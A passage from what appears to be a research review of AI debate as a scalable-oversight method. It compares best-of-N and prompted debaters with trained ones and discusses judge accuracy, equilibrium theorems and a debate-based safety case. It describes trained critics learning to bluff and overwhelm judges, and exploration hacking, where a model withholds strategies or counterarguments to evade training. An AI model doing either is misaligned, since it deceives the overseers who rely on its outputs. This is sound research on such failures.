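| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
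| Static critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Trained critic, random validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

The static critic did as well as the trained one on the share of facts that were correct. *RLAC* calls this result superficial because the generator achieved it partly by writing fewer facts. A reader who mainly wants to avoid errors might still prefer the static critic's result.

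The critics differed more clearly. Late in training, about 81% of the facts that the static critic challenged were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. About 82% of all the generator's facts were true by the end, so the static critic was finding errors hardly better than random picking would, while the trained critic was still finding them at roughly twice the random rate. This comparison is rough because the challenges were made during training, while the 82% figure comes from the test biographies.

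The programming experiment shows a similar decline. Over three rounds, the share of the static critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Better programs contain fewer errors to expose, but this cannot fully explain the decline, since the generator paired with the trained critic improved more. Its final score on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, was 93.3%, compared with 92.1% with the static critic and 91.5% before training. The two final scores differ by two problems, so the evidence that the static critic became less effective at exposing errors is much stronger than the evidence that this made the programs worse.

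*RLAC* therefore supports the worry about fixed critics that sampling could not test, since a generator can learn to avoid their attacks within a few rounds of training. Both debate results could be right if a prompted critic helps at first and then stops helping as the proposer adapts. This is a guess, because Kenton and colleagues don't say whether their frozen critics helped early in training.

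The experiment is weaker evidence on whether a trained critic is safe in debate. In *RLAC*, the critic earns nothing for a bluff because the validator looks up the fact or runs the test, whereas a debate critic earns a reward whenever the judge believes it. When the validator answered at random, training both models left the biographies slightly less accurate than no training. A debate judge is better than random, but without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' trained critic still overwhelmed their judge. Training the critic can keep it from becoming predictable, but whether its new attacks are more accurate depends on how well the judge can check them.

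## What results from untrained debaters imply about debate training

Debate has helped judges in several studies with prompted and best-of-N debaters. It is tempting to conclude that training on debate will work too, but this conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Selecting among a debater's outputs changes its behaviour in the same direction as training would.
2. The existing model already produces the strategies that would decide debates after training, and produces them often enough to sample.
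3. Judge accuracy is the right outcome to measure.
4. The opponent adapts as it would in self-play.
5. A trend under weak optimisation pressure continues under strong pressure.

If one of these premises is false, debate training may still work, but the results from untrained debaters are weaker evidence that it will.

### The direction of selection and training

The best support for the first premise comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning had similar effects on true quality when they reached the same score from the imperfect scorer. Arcadia Alignment also responds to the objection that best-of-N uses only about as many samples as one step of reinforcement learning, while real training takes many steps. It argues that selection acts on the outputs directly, whereas a training step affects them only through a small change in the weights.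 In its experiments, selection raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, and in some settings even best-of-10 made answers worse.

This shows that selection has a strong effect, but not that the effect is in the same direction as training's. Plain prompting can even have the opposite effect to training. Kenton and colleagues told one of their critics to confirm correct solutions, but training taught it to attack nearly every solution. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, critics could agree with the proposer, and both debaters could win the same debate. Training with a zero-sum reward would remove the critic's reason to agree, so the benefits of such a critic might be lost.

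Consultancy may be another case. Judge accuracy fell as selection made consultants more persuasive but showed no clear trend as consultants were trained, though the two studies used different judges. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its method with full training runs, which would test the premise more directly.

### Strategies that sampling can miss

Researchers can sometimes find a judge's weaknesses without training. On the LiveCodeBench programming problems, Arcadia Alignment lowered accuracy just by choosing whichever of twenty solutions the judge scored highest. So even before training, the model wrote some wrong solutions that the judge preferred to correct ones.

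However, training can make a tactic far more common. This happened with the approving comments that Kenton and colleagues' baseline proposer learned to imitate, and with the critic's last-turn denunciations in the 2026 experiment that trained Qwen3 debaters on MATH problems.

Sampling would mostly miss such tactics if they were rare before training. Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions to each of 28 questions, or 1,400 in total. A trick that appears in one solution in a thousand would turn up only once or twice and hardly affect the averages. An equally rare trick in critiques would appear about 70 times, because there were 70,000 critiques, 50 for each solution. But the critiques of any one solution would include it only about 5% of the time, so even a heavily optimised critic could rarely use it.

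### Judge accuracy as a stand-in for better answers

Judge accuracy matters because the judge's verdicts supply the reward. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, the proposer also stayed accurate for longer when the judge stayed reliable.

But judge accuracy and the quality of the model's answers can change independently. In the MATH experiment, the proposer's answers improved while the judge became less accurate. Arcadia Alignment notes that the judge only has to be informative on average, as an imperfect reward model can be. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, judge accuracy rose, but the debaters never chose an answer, so the result does not show whether training would improve the model's answers.

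A judge can even be highly accurate while producing a useless reward. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in 80% of its attempts and a hard question correctly in 20%. A judge that accepts every solution to the easy question and rejects every solution to the hard one is right 80% of the time. But all attempts at the same question receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing. A more relevant measure is how much more often the judge accepts correct solutions than wrong ones to the same question. Experimenters can measure this without training, but only if the debaters give their own answers.

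### An opponent that learns

Among methods that don't train the debaters, nested best-of-N comes closest to providing an opponent that adapts, because it scores each solution against real critiques. Arcadia Alignment detected no benefit from a stronger critic with this method, which suggests that adaptation may matter little under mild pressure.

In self-play, though, the proposer also changes between debates, and reweighting the same 50 solutions cannot reproduce that change. The static critic in *RLAC* became less useful once its generator could learn.

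### Trends beyond the pressure tested

Khan and colleagues' main result was that judge accuracy rose with the debaters' persuasiveness. Arnesen and colleagues provide the best evidence that this trend continues under training, since accuracy also rose over their two rounds of DPO. The MATH experiment is a reason not to extrapolate further, because judge accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 steps in its four-turn run with the weaker judge. A shorter run would not have shown this drop.

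Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* curve, *R* = *d*(α − β*d*), shows why early results can mislead. A larger β means that the scorer's flaws undo the gain sooner. In this example, two judges have the same α of 1 but different values of β:

| | Gain at *n* = 4 | Gain at *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| β = 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

At *n* = 4, the gains under the two judges differ by only a fifth, which a small study could easily miss. At *n* = 1,000, the gain is still large under one judge and almost zero under the other. A test at low pressure mostly measures α, but the outcome of a long training run also depends on β.

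### When debate fails without training

Arcadia Alignment calls success under sampling a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for reinforcement learning to work with a given protocol and type of task. If this is right, researchers can discard a protocol that fails under best-of-N before training any debaters with it.

The claim is plausible because a judge that prefers the model's wrong answers will at first train the model to be worse. But the model can recover from a poor start. When Kenton and colleagues instructed their proposer to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but still peaked at about the usual level.

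Kenton and colleagues seem to contradict the claim more directly when they write that "debate's key benefit emerges over the course of training". In their experiment, debate took longer than the baseline to reach its peak accuracy. Its main advantage appeared later, when the baseline's accuracy fell and debate's did not. A researcher who measured only the starting model's debates could have missed it.

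This is not a clean refutation, because Kenton and colleagues compare their training runs with other teams' inference-only studies rather than with a best-of-N test of their own model. Such a test might have shown the benefit, just as a prompted critic countered overfitting to the judge in Arcadia Alignment's programming experiment. The two experiments also used different tasks, debaters and judges, any of which could change when a critic becomes useful.

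A counterexample to the necessity claim would need debate to fail at every level of selection and then succeed in training, with the same model, judge, prompts and questions. The closest case is rebuttals, which are only one part of a protocol. They did not help the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study, but they helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' study once the critic had learned to bluff. The necessity claim is therefore safer for a whole protocol than for a turn meant to counter behaviour that training produces.

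### What inference-only studies do well

Experiments without training have practical advantages that don't depend on the five premises. They can use frontier models whose weights outside researchers cannot change, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. They are also usually cheaper, unless each question needs a large tree of replies.

Experiments with untrained debaters make it easier to change one thing at a time. Arcadia Alignment, for example, could vary the strength of each player separately without adjusting a training algorithm. Training makes such comparisons harder, because adding a critic to Kenton and colleagues' runs also changed how fast the proposer learned.

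An inexpensive test can also expose a bad protocol before training. Arcadia Alignment's programming experiment showed the danger of optimising against the judge alone, and did so before anyone had trained on that reward. Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before using debate, to test whether the critic gives the judge a usable advantage. A failed audit would also be a warning about training, but a critic that passes at the start may not stay honest once trained.

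For now, inference-only experiments are also the most practical way to study human judges. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human verdicts, too few for even one training step in the MATH experiment, which used 512 debates per step. A developer could train a model to imitate human judges, but would first need to know how people judge debates.

### What the theorems assume about play

Theoretical results on debate depend on how well the debaters play. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) design games in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with an unlimited amount. The judge needs to consult human judgement only a fixed number of times, however long the reasoning is.

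In one debate protocol, debater A claims that a long computation gives a certain result and writes out every step. Debater B then claims that one step is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If A's claim is false, at least one step must be wrong, so B can win by redoing the computation and finding it. If A's claim is true, A can write out the correct steps and B has no error to point to.

In an appendix to the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn such protocols into zero-sum games. A's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts the claim, and B's is one minus that probability. If the claim is true, A has a strategy that wins with probability at least *c*, whatever B does. If the claim is false, B has a strategy that keeps A's chance of winning to at most *s*. The definition requires *c* to be above one half and *s* below it. For one protocol in which human judgements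 are partly random, they prove that *c* = 3/5 and *s* = 2/5. They use this result to justify self-play, because the debater with the correct answer can always secure the larger expected payoff.

The guarantee holds only if the honest debater plays the winning strategy. If debater A writes out 1,000 steps with one error, a debater B who checks every step will win every time, but one who picks a step at random will win one time in a thousand. With the same rules and judge, the judge's accuracy on false claims is therefore 100% with the first B and 0.1% with the second.

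A prompted debater's behaviour comes from its earlier training and its instructions, and nothing in the procedure moves it towards the winning strategy. Best-of-N selection moves it towards that strategy only as far as the sampled arguments allow. A poor result with either kind of debater therefore doesn't count against the theorem, and a good result doesn't confirm that training will find the winning strategy.

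Brown-Cohen and colleagues also define correctness by human judgement, so their proofs do not cover people whom a debater can systematically mislead. Unlike the 2018 proposal, their plan keeps the debate running after training, without human feedback. The system trusts debater A's answer unless debater B points out a flaw. The critic in the MATH experiment would be useless as debater B because it attacked every solution.

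Optimal play does not guarantee honesty in every version of debate either. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a simple game with two possible answers, in which each debater mainly wants the judge to choose its answer. The debaters choose in turn, see the earlier choices, and plan ahead perfectly. If the true answer is slightly easier to support and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, two debaters will both give the right answer, but three will all give the wrong one. The model is highly simplified, but it shows that a safety argument needs to establish both which answers the equilibrium rewards and whether training reaches it.

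### What a safety argument would need from training

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument has four claims:

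1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because debate training continues.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first claim requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much from any other strategy. Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns as evidence that training has converged. Kenton and colleagues' matches between neighbouring checkpoints provide some evidence of this kind, since both players eventually stopped improving. But debaters can also stop improving while much better strategies remain undiscovered.

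Buhl and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might always withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The researchers say they don't yet know how to rule this out, and call it a major gap in their argument.

One proposal is to use best-of-N to check the result of training. Sampling many outputs from a trusted model would estimate how much reward a debater could still gain by exploring. Radhakrishnan did a simpler version of this by applying best-of-16 to a trained debater. A small gain from sampling would be less informative than a large one, because the model might be withholding its best arguments in every sample.

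Another proposed check is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the proposer was probably not withholding better strategies. This check needs a trustworthy judge, because a critic that learns to bluff could lower the proposer's reward even if the proposer had held nothing back.

Studies with untrained debaters are more relevant to the second claim, which requires human judges to be free of large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues propose using trial debates on questions with known answers as evidence for this. They expect random errors to average out over training, but not consistent biases. Judge accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. A judge who is right 75% of the time might make mistakes at random, or always fall for one kind of argument that appears in a quarter of debates. Training with the second judge would teach a debater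 to use that argument. Trial debates with untrained debaters can reveal such a bias only if those debaters already exploit it.

### How training coincides with other differences

The table lists the main studies. "Own" means a debater chose the answer it defended, and the fourth column shows whether the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

| Study | Debaters | Answer | Hidden text | Judge | Outcome | Strongest conclusion supported |
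|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People; prompted GPT-4 | Assigned | Yes | People | Judge accuracy | Skilled human debaters helped judges somewhat more than human consultants did |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Prompted and best-of-N | Assigned | Yes | Models and people | Judge accuracy | More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate over the range tested |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Best-of-4 or less | Mostly assigned | In some tasks | Four models | Judge accuracy | Debate helped most when the judge lacked the text |
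| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Prompted | Own | No | Weaker models | Macro-F1 of verdicts | A critic helped some judges reject wrong solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Nested best-of-N | Own | No | Weaker models | Proposer accuracy | A prompted critic countered overfitting to the judge on some tasks |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Prompted | Assigned | No, but an unfamiliar subject | People and models | Judge accuracy | Debate helped people correct false beliefs |
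| Radhakrishnan, 2023 | PPO and best-of-N | Assigned | Yes | A model, also in training | Judge accuracy | A judge trained on debates improved its lead over a blind judge |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Two rounds of DPO | Assigned | Yes | One fixed model | Judge accuracy | Training the debaters made a fixed judge more accurate |
| MATH experiment, 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Own | No | Two fixed models | Proposer and judge accuracy | Answers can improve while the critic exploits the judge |
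| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Own | No | One fixed model, also weakened | Proposer accuracy and judge's MCC | With a word limit, debate training kept the judge reliable for longer |

The trained studies differ in task, protocol and outcome measure all at once. The reading experiments assigned sides, hid a text from the judge and measured judge accuracy. The mathematics experiments let the proposer choose its answer, hid nothing from the judge and measured proposer accuracy as the main outcome. Any of these differences, or the strength of the training, could explain a difference in their results.

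The reading task allows the closest comparison between best-of-N selection and training. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill for both Khan and colleagues' best-of-N debaters and Arnesen and colleagues' trained ones, despite large differences in the debater models and the preparation of the judges. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many samples would match a round of training. The two teams measured skill with different opponents and judges, so their win rates can't be compared directly.

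Mathematics is a less useful comparison. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little benefit over an unaided judge on text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, including mathematics, whereas the 2026 team found a clear benefit on mathematics after training. Training may not explain the difference, because the 2026 experiment also used newer models and let the proposer give its own answer. Its baseline was a proposer trained without a critic rather than an unaided judge, and it mainly measured the quality of the answers rather than the judge's verdicts.

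Comparisons within a study, such as Arnesen and colleagues' comparison of checkpoints, avoid many of these problems. Radhakrishnan came closest to comparing best-of-N selection with training, because he used both on the same model and questions. However, he found no strong relation between a debater's rating and judge accuracy, so there was little trend for selection to predict. None of these studies compares best-of-N with training on the same model, judge and questions in debates where the proposer chooses its own answer.
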